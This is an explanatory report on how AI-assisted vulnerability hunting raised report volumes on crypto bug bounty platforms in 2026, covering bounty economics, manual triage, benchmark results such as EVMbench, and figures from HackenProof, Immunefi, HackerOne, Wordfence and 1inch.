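# AI-assisted bug reports and AI triage on crypto bug bounty platforms in 2026

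## How crypto bug bounties worked and how reports were sorted before 2026

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by a software owner to pay outsiders who report security flaws in the software. Crypto services run these programs because their software holds money directly. A lending market or an exchange on a blockchain is largely code, and a mistake in that code can let a stranger take all the money it holds. During 2026, the companies that host crypto programs received a surge of reports of flaws that people had found or written up with AI models, and by November the companies were also using AI to sort the reports. Before that, people did most of the sorting.

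The owner first publishes a scope, which lists the code, versions and kinds of harm that qualify for payment. Researchers from outside the project then look for flaws in the code and report them in the hope of a reward. Most owners use a platform, a company that hosts programs for many owners, takes in the reports, often sorts them, and handles payment. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, stress that this divides control. The owner decides what to pay for and how much, while the platform decides who may submit and on what conditions.

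*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four stages: a researcher submits a report, reviewers check it, the owner fixes the flaw, and the owner pays. Only the first report that the program accepts as a real, new flaw in scope earns money, a rule that *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) calls winner-take-all. Later reports of the same flaw are duplicates and usually earn nothing, so researchers hurry. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) blamed this rush for many of the thin, careless reports that programs received.

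### The platforms

Immunefi and HackenProof both focus on crypto. Mitchell Amador founded Immunefi in Lisbon in 2020, according to Tech.eu's *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi* (2025). DeFi, or decentralized finance, means financial services that run as code on a blockchain. HackenProof also hosts programs for crypto companies' websites and apps, and had 53,587 members at the end of 2025, according to *HackenProof Web3 Security Report 2025* (Demirska, 2026). HackerOne is a general platform with millions of users, but Immunefi found only six live crypto programs on it.

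Estimates of each crypto platform's size depend on who is counting. Demirska, who works for HackenProof, counts 102 new public programs there in 2025 and 46 at Immunefi. Immunefi objects that HackenProof splits one customer into several listings. The objection has some merit, since HackenProof (2026) lists the crypto project Citrea twice among its January 2026 launches, once for its web apps and once for its smart contracts.

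Immunefi prefers to count critical flaws, the most serious rank, and claims about 92% of those that researchers have reported in live crypto code. Its own count is 1,143 confirmed reports. It had no internal data for HackenProof, so it estimated a maximum of 79 by taking total payouts from 16 qualifying programs and assuming that every dollar had gone to a critical flaw at the minimum reward. HackenProof's *Managed Vulnerability Triage Services* advertises more than 1,100 critical vulnerabilities. The two companies are probably counting different things, since HackenProof's figure isn't limited to blockchain code. Immunefi very likely leads in smart contracts, but the 92% depends on its own estimates of its rivals' counts.

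### Why crypto programs pay so much

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. Anyone can inspect its code. Immunefi's 2021 essay *A DeFi Security Standard*, which set out the company's model, points out that thieves as well as researchers can find flaws in open code. It adds that projects copy one another's code, so the same flaw can appear in several protocols (crypto services run by smart contracts). The teams behind these protocols often consist of just a few developers.

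Smart contracts are also hard to repair. OpenZeppelin, a crypto security firm, explains that nobody can change one once it is live unless the developers planned for upgrades. Users like this because they don't have to trust the developers, but it also leaves bugs in place, and an attacker who finds one first can take the money immediately. Large recoveries are rare. The exchange GMX got back more than $40.5 million after a hack in 2025, which Demirska lists as the year's most successful recovery. LlamaRisk's *Bug Bounty Landscape for Assets listed on Aave*, a 2025 review by a risk adviser to the lending protocol Aave, treats such losses as irreversible, which is slightly too strong.

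In 2021, Immunefi tied rewards to the money at risk. It said a critical flaw should earn up to 10% of the funds it endangers, so a bug that threatens $10 million would pay up to $1 million. A thief could take the full $10 million but would then have to launder it and risk prison. Immunefi argued that a legal reward of a tenth as much would look attractive by comparison.

Protocols may struggle to fund a reward of a tenth of the money at risk. In *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, the security researcher samczsun points out that a protocol can spend its own treasury but has no legal authority to spend its users' deposits, so the risk grows with deposits but the security budget does not. Scaled rewards may also tempt researchers to delay reporting a flaw until deposits rise. samczsun would rather spend the money on repeat audits, in which a protocol hires specialists to re-examine the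 whole codebase. Immunefi had anticipated the funding problem and suggested that protocols pay in newly issued tokens or ask users to approve in advance a payment from deposits. samczsun thinks users are very unlikely to agree before a crisis.

Owners cap the reward. One program on Immunefi pays 10% of the funds directly affected, with a minimum of $10,000 and a maximum of $50,000. The reward therefore grows only when the funds at risk are between $100,000 and $500,000, and a flaw that threatens $100 million earns the same as one that threatens $1 million. LlamaRisk reviewed 47 assets and judged that 33 had adequate bounties for their size. It also found that the stablecoin issuer Tether offered at most $10,000 against more than $160 billion in value.

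Actual payouts are well below the advertised maximums. The median payment for a critical flaw on Immunefi is $20,000. The mean is $114,355, raised by a few very large awards, including one of $10 million. Lido, a large protocol that offers up to $2 million, paid a little over $395,000 for 43 reports between May 2021 and August 2026, or about $9,200 per report, according to its *Bug Bounty Program with Immunefi*.

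### How often a program finds something serious

Immunefi's strongest argument for running a program comes from the same payout data, which cover 593 programs from January 2021 to February 2026. Among programs at least a year old, 61.4% had paid for at least one confirmed critical flaw. The share was 87.2% among those at least three years old and 93.9% among those at least five years old.

Immunefi sells the service it is measuring here, and takes a 10% fee on payouts from owners who don't buy a subscription, according to its *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported*. Still, the count is hard to inflate because it includes only flaws that an owner agreed to pay for. The bigger weakness is that the five-year figure of 93.9% covers only Immunefi's earliest customers. To qualify, a program had to open by about February 2021, within roughly a year of Immunefi's own founding. Lido joined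 that May, so it just misses the cut. The three-year figure is probably more useful to a new customer, and it is high enough to show that an owner can't safely ignore its reports, because one of them is likely to matter a great deal eventually.

### Sorting reports by hand

Triage is the process of finding that report by deciding whether each submission is in scope, new, real and serious before the software's engineers work on it. Ockers describes the manual steps on a general bug bounty platform in *HackerOne's In-Depth Approach to Vulnerability Triage and Validation*, and crypto platforms followed much the same order.

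An analyst first acknowledges the report and compares it with the scope. This step takes the least effort, but the analyst still has to understand the attack well enough to tell whether an exclusion applies. For example, the default exclusions that Immunefi recommends to owners rule out losses caused by wrong data from an outside price feed, but not losses caused by an attacker who manipulates the feed.

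The analyst then looks for duplicates by checking the report against other researchers' earlier submissions and the flaws listed in past audits. Two reports may also describe different symptoms of the same mistake, in which case the analyst has to trace both back to the code.

A proof of concept is working code or exact steps that show a flaw can be exploited, and crypto programs have strict requirements for it. Immunefi's *How to Submit Bug Reports That Get Paid* requires a runnable attack and does not accept a list of steps or a sketch of the code. Immunefi's triage team checks that the proof is included and is relevant to the claimed harm. The team has to read the code to do this, because code can run without errors and still demonstrate nothing relevant.

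Then the analyst reproduces the attack on a private local copy of the blockchain, because running an exploit against live contracts is itself an attack, and Immunefi permanently bans researchers who do it. The analyst has to set up the right version of the code in the right state, run the attack and see whether the money moves. For a complicated protocol, this probably takes most of the skilled time.

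If the flaw is real, the analyst ranks its severity as low, medium, high or critical, which largely determines the payment. Immunefi ranks smart contract flaws by their consequences. Direct theft or permanent freezing of users' funds is critical, a temporary freeze is high, and a contract's failure to deliver promised returns without losing value is low. An attack that needs special privileges may be ranked one level lower or not qualify at all.

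The reply to the researcher comes last and can turn into a long exchange. HackenProof's *Manage reports* gives the owner the final say on severity and reward. A researcher who expected a critical payout may well contest a medium one. Immunefi offers mediation and, in programs that have signed up for it, binding arbitration in London. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells the software company's own engineers to "trust but verify" the conclusions of HackerOne's analysts, so some reports get a second skilled check after the platform's.

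The published time estimates are for whole reports. Elastic, a software company with a program on HackerOne, estimates that a typical report takes a senior security engineer 30 to 60 minutes. HackerOne's staffing suggests a similar figure. According to Ockers, it has more than 45 analysts for more than 4,000 reports a week. That is about 89 reports per analyst, or roughly 27 minutes per report in a 40-hour week. This average includes both reports that are closed quickly and reports that take a long time to reproduce. Ockers's page has no date, but a HackerOne presentation (2025) gives the same average first response time of 11 hours, so the page's figures seem to describe the period before the surge.

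Human triagers also made errors. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of HackerOne reports that had nearly the same content but different outcomes, and found that researchers with higher reputations tended to get the better outcome in borderline cases. This is a correlation in published reports, which over-represent valid ones, but it is a reason not to treat manual triage as a perfect standard for judging AI.

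### Most reports were already worthless

Bad reports were already common before the surge of 2026. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) put duplicates alone at 30–40% of submissions to bug bounty programs. The software company Grafana Labs (2024) wrote that its engineers spent most of their triage time on reports that were clearly out of scope or invalid. HackerOne gives the invalid share as 60–80%, a figure it was already using by mid-2025. HackerOne sells triage and has an incentive to quote a high number, but Wordfence (2025), which runs a program for flaws in WordPress software, counted 307 out-of-scope reports and 158 in-scope reports in November 2025.

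The lending protocol Compound's bug bounty program used some automation to sort reports before 2026, but people closed most of them. The program received 69 reports between December 2024 and November 2025. Immunefi, which was asking Compound to renew its contract, reported that human triagers had closed 49 of them and automated filters 12. Compound's *Immunefi Bug Bounty Program Renewal* (2026), put to a vote in January, instead credited all 61 closures to expert triagers. Only eight reports reached Compound's team as priorities, and the program paid out a total of $6,000, less than a third of the median payment for one critical flaw.

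Programs put up with this because reports take almost no effort to send and missing a real one could lose a program all its funds. If a report has one chance in a thousand of earning Immunefi's median critical payout, it is worth $20 to the sender on average, which is plenty for a few minutes' work. Checking a thousand such reports at Elastic's lower figure of half an hour each takes 500 hours of a senior engineer's time, which would probably cost the program more than the bounty. Many bad reports can be dismissed faster, so this estimate is too high, but it would have to be far too high for the checking to cost less than the bounty.

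Chatbots had already widened that gap after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Immunefi's *ChatGPT Security Report* describes a flood of reports written in fluent technical prose. They cited functions that did not exist in the code, and none contained a real vulnerability. By January 2023, Immunefi had banned 15 people over such reports, according to Thomas (2023). People could now produce a report with very little effort, but the chatbot could not find flaws, so good prose was no longer a sign that the author knew the code.

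### December 2025 and January 2026

At the end of 2025, the platforms' main defences were still analysts, simple filters and rules aimed at repeat offenders. Immunefi warned in its guide that AI-generated reports could lead to warnings or bans. Oyama and colleagues note that Sherlock, another crypto platform, had withheld payouts since July 2023 from researchers whose record of valid reports was too short or too poor. According to HackenProof's documentation, 95% of customers leave triage to its team, which promises to review every report within two hours during business hours and within 16 hours at worst.

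HackenProof received 16,890 reports in 2025, or about 1,400 a month. In January 2026 it received 2,947, about twice that monthly average. The January count includes reports from contests, time-limited events in which many researchers examine the same code, and a single month could be an outlier. HackenProof didn't separately count AI-assisted reports, meaning those for which an AI model found the flaw, wrote the text, or both. Also in January, curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its paid bug bounty program after a flood of AI-generated reports.

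## February 2026: stronger AI models and the start of the surge

Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the AI-driven surge began in February 2026, after the release of stronger models and tools. Lee calls January the "human-only submission era" and says reports at least doubled across the industry. HackenProof also points to February and names Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released on February 5. According to Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, HackenProof attributes the surge to the model's ability to work through larger codebases and stay on a task for longer.

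Neither company gives counts of AI-assisted reports before and after February. Both seem to infer the cause mainly from the timing, and both sell triage, which becomes more attractive during a surge. Their explanation is still reasonable, because tests published that month showed that models had become considerably better at finding and exploiting real flaws.

### How a model searches code

The chatbots of 2023 could only write text. They could not check their answers about the code users pasted in, which led to the reports about functions that did not exist. By early 2026, people could run a model as an agent. The model issues a command, a surrounding program runs it on a computer and returns the result, and the model then picks the next command. This lets the model open files, run code and check its guesses.

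To search a smart contract for bugs, the agent generally starts by reading the repository (the project's folder of code) and working out which functions move money and who may call them. It looks for patterns that have caused trouble elsewhere, such as a withdrawal function that sends the money before updating the user's balance. An attacker's contract could call that function again before the update and collect the same balance twice. Programmers call this old mistake reentrancy. Something elsewhere in the code may block the second call, so the agent tests its suspicion by writing a small attack and running it on a private copy of the blockchain. If the attack fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the attack and tries again. If the attacker ends up with more money than before, the agent can use the attack as a proof of concept and write the report around it, all in one session.

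Blockchains suit this loop unusually well. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, point out that the same transactions from the same starting state always give the same result, and that testers can copy a live system into isolation. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks that finding flaws may suit language models better than any other problem in software engineering. Flaws follow patterns, there are plenty of public examples, and a model can check each attempt and learn from it.

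HackenProof's point about larger codebases and longer tasks is consistent with this. The check that makes a suspicious line harmless is often in a different contract. A model that can't process both contracts together will miss flaws that depend on both and report flaws that the second contract prevents.

Researchers can save time and money, though, by skipping the testing step and asking for a report as soon as they have a suspected bug. The company XBOW built an AI tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and topped HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's head, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, credits that success to confirming findings with ordinary software instead of a language model, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Many people who run a model on a bounty program have not built software to confirm its findings.

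### Anthropic's study of Opus 4.6

On the day of the model's release, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. They put the model in a simulated computer with each project's latest code, standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers (programs that feed software many random inputs to make it fail). They gave it no instructions on using these tools and no specialised software to guide the search.

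The team looked only for memory corruption, where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, because such errors are easy to confirm. Either the program crashes or a monitoring tool catches the bad access. Opus 4.6 then critically reviewed its own list of crashes, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's own researchers, later joined by outside researchers, checked every flaw before reporting it.

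In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, for example, Opus 4.6 tried fuzzing and reading the code directly but found nothing. It then went through the project's history of changes, found an earlier security fix, and searched for other places that called the same function without the fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program.

The flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, was subtler. The code relied on compressed data being smaller than the original, which it almost always is. But the compression method keeps a fixed-size table and inserts a reset marker when the table fills up, so a carefully chosen image can grow when compressed and overflow the memory set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues note that fuzzers could run every line of that code and still miss the flaw, because triggering it takes a specific sequence of operations.

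The study is good evidence that a widely available model could find serious flaws without expert guidance, but it is weaker evidence about crypto, because the flaws that drain smart contracts are mostly logic errors. The code runs normally but pays the wrong person, so there is no crash to watch for. The study also omits how many suspected flaws turned out to be wrong, which would matter most to a platform. Fixes already lagged behind discoveries. Guy Azari, a former Microsoft security researcher, said that only two or three of the 500 flaws had been fixed by late February, according to Slashdot's *AI Can Find Hundreds of Software Bugs* (2026).

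### EVMbench

A test aimed at smart contracts followed on February 18. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that the AI company built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, using 117 serious flaws from 40 past audits. Most came from contests on the platform Code4rena. EVMbench has three parts:

- In detection, an agent examines a repository, and its score is the share of the auditors' known flaws that it finds.
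- In patching, the agent has to fix the code so that the attack fails and the software still works.
- In exploitation, the agent has to steal the funds from contracts on a local test blockchain. A program replays its transactions and checks the balances.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had the best exploitation score at 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Detection was harder. Opus 4.6 led with 45.6%, and GPT-5.3-Codex patched 41.5% of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw instead of checking the rest of the code. Detection is probably the more relevant score for bug bounties, since researchers must find the flaws themselves.

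Peng and colleagues repeated the test between February 28 and March 8 with 26 combinations of models, settings and surrounding software, on a version of the benchmark with 120 flaws. Their best detection score was 47.5%, close to the original result. They worried that models had memorised some answers, because about 36 of the 40 repositories were public before August 2025. So they collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, too late to be in any of the models' training data. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws involved. But when five agents each tried to carry out all 22 attacks, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

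An agent that often spots the right line but can't complete the attack will send a bounty platform plausible reports with no working proof, and someone has to check which ones are real. Neither version of the test penalises false alarms, so an agent that listed one real flaw and a hundred imaginary ones would get the same detection score as an agent that listed only the real one. OpenZeppelin (2026) also found that at least four flaws labelled high severity in the benchmark's answer key were not exploitable in practice, though four out of roughly 120 would shift the scores by a few points at most.

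These results went out of date quickly. All the models in both tests were public by February 19, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) links that model to a jump in published severe flaws. Because exploitation scores had doubled in six months, the February figures are best read as a minimum for what researchers could do by late 2026.

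### How much reports grew

The growth figures from the three platforms are very similar, mostly because of a coincidence in their baselines. Ng gives the figures for HackenProof and Immunefi, and Lee gives HackerOne's. The Wordfence row comes from Wordfence's own monthly counts.

| Platform | Period | Compared with | Growth in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackenProof | Monthly average, July–September 2026 | December 2025 | about 140% |
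| Immunefi | January–September 2026 | a year earlier | 136% |
| HackerOne | July–September 2026 | a year earlier | 130% |
| Wordfence | March 2026 | October 2025 | 253% |

Immunefi's figure includes January, before the supposed turning point. If its reports had not grown that month, and its 2025 reports had been spread evenly across the year, growth over the other eight months would have had to be about 153% to produce the same total. HackerOne's figure covers only the third quarter, its busiest on record and 22% above the second. Its growth had been slower in spring. An April announcement put it at 76% over the year before, with a record in March, according to TechIntelPro's *HackerOne Introduces h1 Validation to Help Enterprises Manage Surge in AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities* (2026).

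HackenProof's choice of baseline makes an even bigger difference. It received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in December, so December had roughly 2,500. Based on its total for 2025, the other eleven months averaged only about 1,300. If both figures count the same things, reports had nearly doubled by December, two months before Opus 4.6 came out. The third-quarter rate was more than four times the monthly average for 2025.

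None of these percentages adjusts for the number of programs, and new programs attract reports with or without AI. HackenProof added many public programs in 2025, and its own report says launches across the industry peaked in October. Immunefi may also have gained customers from Code4rena, which closed in 2026 according to The Ritz Herald's *Only Months After Winning Australia's Most Exclusive Visa* (2026), a largely promotional article about a triage startup. Any customers who moved would have added to Immunefi's report count.

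HackenProof's monthly recaps don't show in which month its surge began. After 2,947 reports in January, Demirska (2026), in *HackenProof Bug Bounty Payouts Recap*, gives 130 for February, which is either a mistake or a count of something narrower, such as paid reports. HackenProof (2026) published no total for March. Drahalina (2026), in *HackenProof Bug Bounty Payouts Recap*, gives 5,212 for April, so monthly reports rose by 77% between January and April.

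Reports then rose to 7,785 in May before falling to 6,316 in June and 5,054 in July, according to Drahalina, and to 4,172 in August, according to HackenProof (2026). The third quarter could average 6,100 reports a month only if September had about 9,100, more than twice August's total. This is possible, since HackerOne's reports also peaked in September, but the quarterly average may well use a different count from the monthly recaps.

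### Did the surge begin in February?

The best check from outside crypto is Wordfence's WordPress program, which publishes a monthly count and since late November 2025 has asked researchers whether they used AI.

| Month | Reports | Duplicates | Duplicates as share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 486 | 47 | 10% |
| November 2025 | 746 | 115 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 759 | 83 | 11% |
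| January 2026 | 897 | 72 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 1,078 | 124 | 12% |
| March 2026 | 1,718 | 346 | 20% |

Reports were already rising in autumn. Wordfence counted a 20% increase in February, only slightly more than January's 18%, before a sharp 59% increase in March. This timing is compatible with the February model releases as a cause, since people may have needed a few weeks to try the models and set up tools before submitting reports. It is less compatible with a sudden change in February itself.

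Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions with declared AI use rose from 16% in the first full week of tracking to about 66% by March or April. It also claims that volume had grown 453% since October, but the monthly counts show a smaller rise of 253%, from 486 reports in October to 1,718 in March.

The AI shares and monthly totals show roughly where the growth came from. If 16% of the 759 reports Wordfence received in December and 66% of those it received in March used AI, then AI-assisted reports rose from about 120 to 1,130. Reports without AI were roughly flat, going from about 640 to 580, so AI-assisted reports account for all of the increase. This is fairly strong evidence that AI drove the growth between December and March, stronger than anything the crypto platforms have published.

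The answers are self-reported, however. Wordfence argues that researchers have no reason to lie because it pays the same whether or not they use AI. But some platforms had threatened to ban people over AI-generated reports, so part of the change may be that researchers were more willing to admit AI use in March than in November.

AI also explains the first jump less well. Wordfence counted 746 reports in November, 260 more than in October. If 16% of November's reports used AI, that would be only about 120 reports, less than half the increase even if nobody had used AI in October.

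Wordfence offered double bounties for its most dangerous class of flaws until April 6, which probably drew in some newcomers. Reports fell by a quarter in April, to 1,288, according to Wordfence. The surge came from more people taking part, since the number of active researchers rose from 151 in January to 321 in March while reports per researcher fell slightly, from 5.9 to 5.4. But the promotion is unlikely to have caused the rise in accepted reports of cross-site scripting, a common web flaw it didn't cover, which nearly tripled from 43 to 123.

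HackerOne's own earlier statements conflict with the description of January as "human-only". According to BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'*, 70% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed used AI tools in their work. In October, HackerOne (2025) announced that autonomous agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports. Based on HackerOne's weekly volume and its estimate of the share of invalid reports, the agents contributed only around 1% of a year's valid reports, so "mostly human-led" would have been a fair description of January. Curl's maintainers had complained about weak AI-written reports since early 2024, according to Sims' *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*.

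Counts of published flaws suggest the surge started later. The Decoder reports that the research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high-severity and critical flaws from 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The climb began in April. But owners usually publish a flaw some time after receiving the report, so reports sent in February and March could easily appear in the April and May figures. CyberScoop found that reports from older models and open-source tools were already flooding bounty programs as the newer systems were arriving.

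Most likely, reports began to rise in late 2025, partly for reasons unrelated to AI, and stronger models made the rise much steeper in February and March. Opus 4.6 was probably one of several causes. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day, and no platform has published figures on which models researchers used.

### Why the same flaw arrives many times

Duplicate reports increase when many people become good at finding the same flaws. Suppose 20 people examine code with one flaw, and each has a 5% chance of spotting it. On average they send one report in total, and there is a 36% chance that nobody finds the flaw. If each of them instead uses a model that finds it half the time, they send ten reports on average, nine of them duplicates. The owner is then almost certain to hear about the flaw, but has to process about ten reports to fix it.

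This assumes that each person's chances are independent, but they are closely linked when people run similar models on the same code. In the test by Peng and colleagues on 22 real thefts, all or nearly all of the agents found the same six flaws. Almost everyone who looks will report a flaw of that kind, while a flaw that one model misses is more likely to be missed by the others too. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that a crowd is valuable because its members think differently, and that more models trained on similar data may not add much variety.

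According to Lee, programs with open-source code in scope received even more reports than other public programs, partly because many researchers were scanning the same repositories. Crypto programs are highly exposed to this because their code is public. YesWeHack's *Scaling Bug Bounty triage in the AI era* (2026) also describes a rise in duplicate reports on the company's general platform.

Duplicate reports at Wordfence rose from 72 in January to 346 in March, nearly a fivefold increase, while total reports less than doubled. The higher volume alone could account for most of the rise in duplicates, so similar models need not be the whole explanation. If the number of flaws within reach stays the same, doubling the reports roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could describe the same flaw. March's duplicate rate of 20% was still below the 30–40% that researchers estimated for bug bounties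 in general in 2022.

Only the first report of a bug earns money, so competition from people with the same tools also discourages checking. A researcher who spends an afternoon confirming a model's finding may lose the reward to someone who ran a similar model that morning and submitted the result without reading it.

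## March to June 2026: what the reports contained and how programs first responded

Submissions to some programs grew much faster than submissions to the platforms as a whole. Cosmos Labs, which develops the software behind the Cosmos blockchains, reported a 900% rise, to between 20 and 50 a day. It said both valid and invalid reports had increased. By Elastic's estimate of 30 to 60 minutes per report, a senior engineer would need at least ten hours to check even 20 reports.

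The developers of the cryptocurrency Decred saw a similar tenfold rise over a year. Decred's *Program Delays* (2026), posted on April 13, attributes it to AI tools for analysing code and warns researchers of a backlog of seven to ten days. The developers kept the program open because they thought the valid reports were still worth the work of handling the invalid ones. Less than five weeks later, they suspended it until they had some protection against spam. Decred's *Bounty Program Hiatus* (2026) describes reports that were still increasing in number while getting longer and worse.

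### What 1inch received and what it paid for

The most detailed figures for a single crypto company come from 1inch, whose software searches several exchanges for the best price on a trade. One of its six programs on HackenProof covers Aqua, a system that lets people offer tokens for trade while keeping them in their own wallets. According to *1inch Bug Bounty Report* (Horlan, 2026), 217 researchers sent 472 reports about Aqua between January and June, and 1inch paid for nine of them, or 1.9%. Of those nine, one was high severity, one medium and seven low. Horlan is HackenProof's chief technology officer, but 1inch (2026) published the same figures, along with those for its other programs.

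| 1inch program | Reports | Researchers | Paid reports | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aqua | 472 | 217 | 9 | 1.9% |
| Smart Contract | 267 | 122 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Business | 111 | 89 | 9 | 8.1% |
| Wallet | 85 | 67 | 6 | 7.1% |
| Web | 68 | 45 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Infrastructure | 52 | 45 | 4 | 7.7% |

Across all six programs, 1inch paid for 32 of 1,055 reports, or 3.0%. The two programs for smart contract code, Aqua and Smart Contract, received 70% of the reports but only 12 of the 32 paid ones. 1inch paid for 1.6% of the reports to these two programs and 6.3% of those to the other four. Researchers sent about 2.2 reports each to the two smart contract programs and 1.2 to 1.5 each to the others.

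Public code probably explains part of this gap. Aqua may also have had fewer flaws left to find, because three security companies had already audited it.

The Smart Contract program opened in January 2024, before the surge, and had received 564 reports by late November 2026, according to HackenProof's *1inch*. Nearly half arrived in the first six months of 2026, about 45 a month, compared with about 10 a month over the rest of the program's life. 1inch advertises rewards of up to $500,000 through the program and has paid a total of $14,000.

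### Two of the paid flaws

A researcher called Z3rco found Aqua's one high-severity flaw. Someone who offers tokens for trade, called a maker, can attach extra steps to the trade. One piece of software packed these choices into a compact code, but another interpreted the code differently when the trade ran. A person accepting the offer could exploit the mismatch to redirect the maker's tokens. Z3rco supplied a working proof of concept in which the maker lost funds.

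The researcher dantehrani found a low-severity flaw in orders that sell tokens gradually. These orders limit how much a buyer can take in a given period, but the code compared the amount the buyer paid with the amount available to buy, which are quantities of two different tokens. Suppose a maker is selling digital dollars for ether at 2,000 dollars per ether, and the limit for this hour is 10,000 dollars. A buyer who pays 50 ether would get 100,000 dollars, ten times the limit, but the code compares 50 with 10,000 and allows the trade.

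Both are logic errors, so a reader has to know what each value in the code stands for to spot them. A vague report that Aqua "may mishandle limits" would have looked much like dantehrani's at first glance, and a triager would have had to read the same code to reject it.

### Why "paid" is narrower than "valid"

The 1.9% is the share of reports that earned money. The share that described real flaws was almost certainly higher, mainly because of duplicates. If other researchers had submitted four more reports of each of the nine paid flaws, 45 reports, or 9.5%, would have described real flaws, and 1inch would still have paid for nine. Horlan doesn't give the number of duplicates but says some valid findings earned no bounty.

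HackenProof uses the word "valid" in two ways. Some programs charge submission fees, and for refunds of those fees, HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements* counts a report as valid only if the program paid a bounty for it. The same document also says that a duplicate confirms a valid issue.

Whether a report is paid also depends on scope. 1inch paid dantehrani even though the flaw was technically out of scope, but it could have declined. On June 11, 1inch also opened a separate program on Immunefi for improvements to Aqua that its main program there would exclude. Immunefi's *1inch* (2026) lists rewards of $100 to $25,000 for these improvements. 1inch evidently thought some reports outside the normal scope were worth paying for, and HackenProof's count of paid reports can't include any that went to Immunefi.

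Neither company recorded how many of the 1,055 reports used AI. A low share of paid reports isn't enough to infer it, because even in the year before the surge, only eight of Compound's 69 reports reached its team as priorities. Aqua's program opened only in November 2025, so it has no normal period for comparison. The figures show only how many of the reports were worth paying for at one company.

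By late November, Aqua's program had received 657 reports and paid $21,800. At half an hour per report, Elastic's lower estimate, checking them all would take about 330 hours. If an hour of skilled time costs more than about $66, the checking would have cost more than the bounties. Much of that cost falls on HackenProof, which triages the reports for 1inch.

### Real findings increased as well

HackerOne's figures are more encouraging. In an April press release, the company said that submissions had grown 76% in a year, while the share of findings it confirmed as exploitable had held steady at about 25%. So for every 100 reports a year earlier, it was now getting 176, of which about 44 described exploitable flaws, up from 25, and 132 did not, up from 75. High and critical flaws rose to 32% of the total from a usual 26–28%. If that is a share of confirmed flaws, the number of serious ones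 roughly doubled.

HackerOne published these percentages, without the underlying counts, while launching a service that checks whether flaws are exploitable. A growing number of real flaws would give customers a good reason to buy that service. The 25% confirmed share is, however, consistent with HackerOne's older estimate that 60–80% of reports were invalid.

Standoff Bug Bounty, run by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, serves Russian companies and isn't a crypto platform, but it had a similar surge in reports. Its product director attributes the surge mainly to AI tools. According to Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026), the platform received 18,400 reports between January and September 2026 and accepted 4,700 of them, or about 26%. That was 48% more than the 3,200 it accepted in the same months of 2025. Confirmed high and critical flaws rose by 68%, from 792 to 1,334.

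The share of reports accepted fell considerably. Standoff received 7,870 reports in all of 2025, according to CNews' *Итоги года на Standoff Bug Bounty* (2026), so the 3,200 it accepted in nine months were at least 41% of those received by then. The number it did not accept rose from at most 4,670 to 13,700, nearly three times as many, though some of these may still have been waiting for a decision.

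CNews also says that 2,909 reports in all of 2025 were both unique and accepted for payment. That is fewer than the 3,200 Kommersant gives for nine months, so Kommersant's "accepted" must include unpaid reports. By the stricter count, the accepted share had already dropped from about 44% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. Standoff more than doubled its number of programs that year and gained many new researchers, so AI probably isn't the only reason for the decline.

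1inch's 3% counts paid reports, HackerOne's 25% counts exploitable flaws and Standoff's 26% counts accepted reports, so the three shouldn't be ranked against each other. The trends are more informative. HackerOne and Standoff both found many more real flaws than a year earlier, and a larger share of them were serious. The number of bad reports grew at least as fast as the number of real flaws at HackerOne, and much faster at Standoff. 1inch's figures don't include a trend, but they show how bad the ratio can get for one owner with public code. Aqua's triagers went through about 52 reports for each one that 1inch paid for.

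This made the problem harder to handle than ordinary spam. An owner who ignored every report that looked AI-written would probably have missed more real flaws in 2026 than in 2025.

### Who sent the bad reports

Bugcrowd, another general platform, investigated where its weak reports came from after its queues grew by more than 334% in three weeks. The number of reports arriving may not have quadrupled, because even a modest rise can make a queue grow this quickly when uncleared reports pile up. Many of the reports had thin evidence and text that followed a template.

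Some reports came from new researchers who ran AI agents and submitted the results without checking them. Alexander Kolesov of the Russian security company Innostage described this group to Kommersant as people from other fields who had seen bug bounties advertised as a way to earn money, and who typed requests such as "break the site" into an AI tool. Other reports came from automated systems that sent them in bulk with only small differences.

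Bugcrowd claims that some security companies were using its triagers to train AI systems. They appeared to send low-detail reports from several accounts and record which ones Bugcrowd accepted. Each verdict then served as feedback on the accuracy of the company's model, and Bugcrowd paid for the labour. Bugcrowd inferred this from patterns in the accounts and did not name the companies. If Bugcrowd is right, rejecting reports wouldn't discourage these companies, because a rejection is as useful to them as an acceptance.

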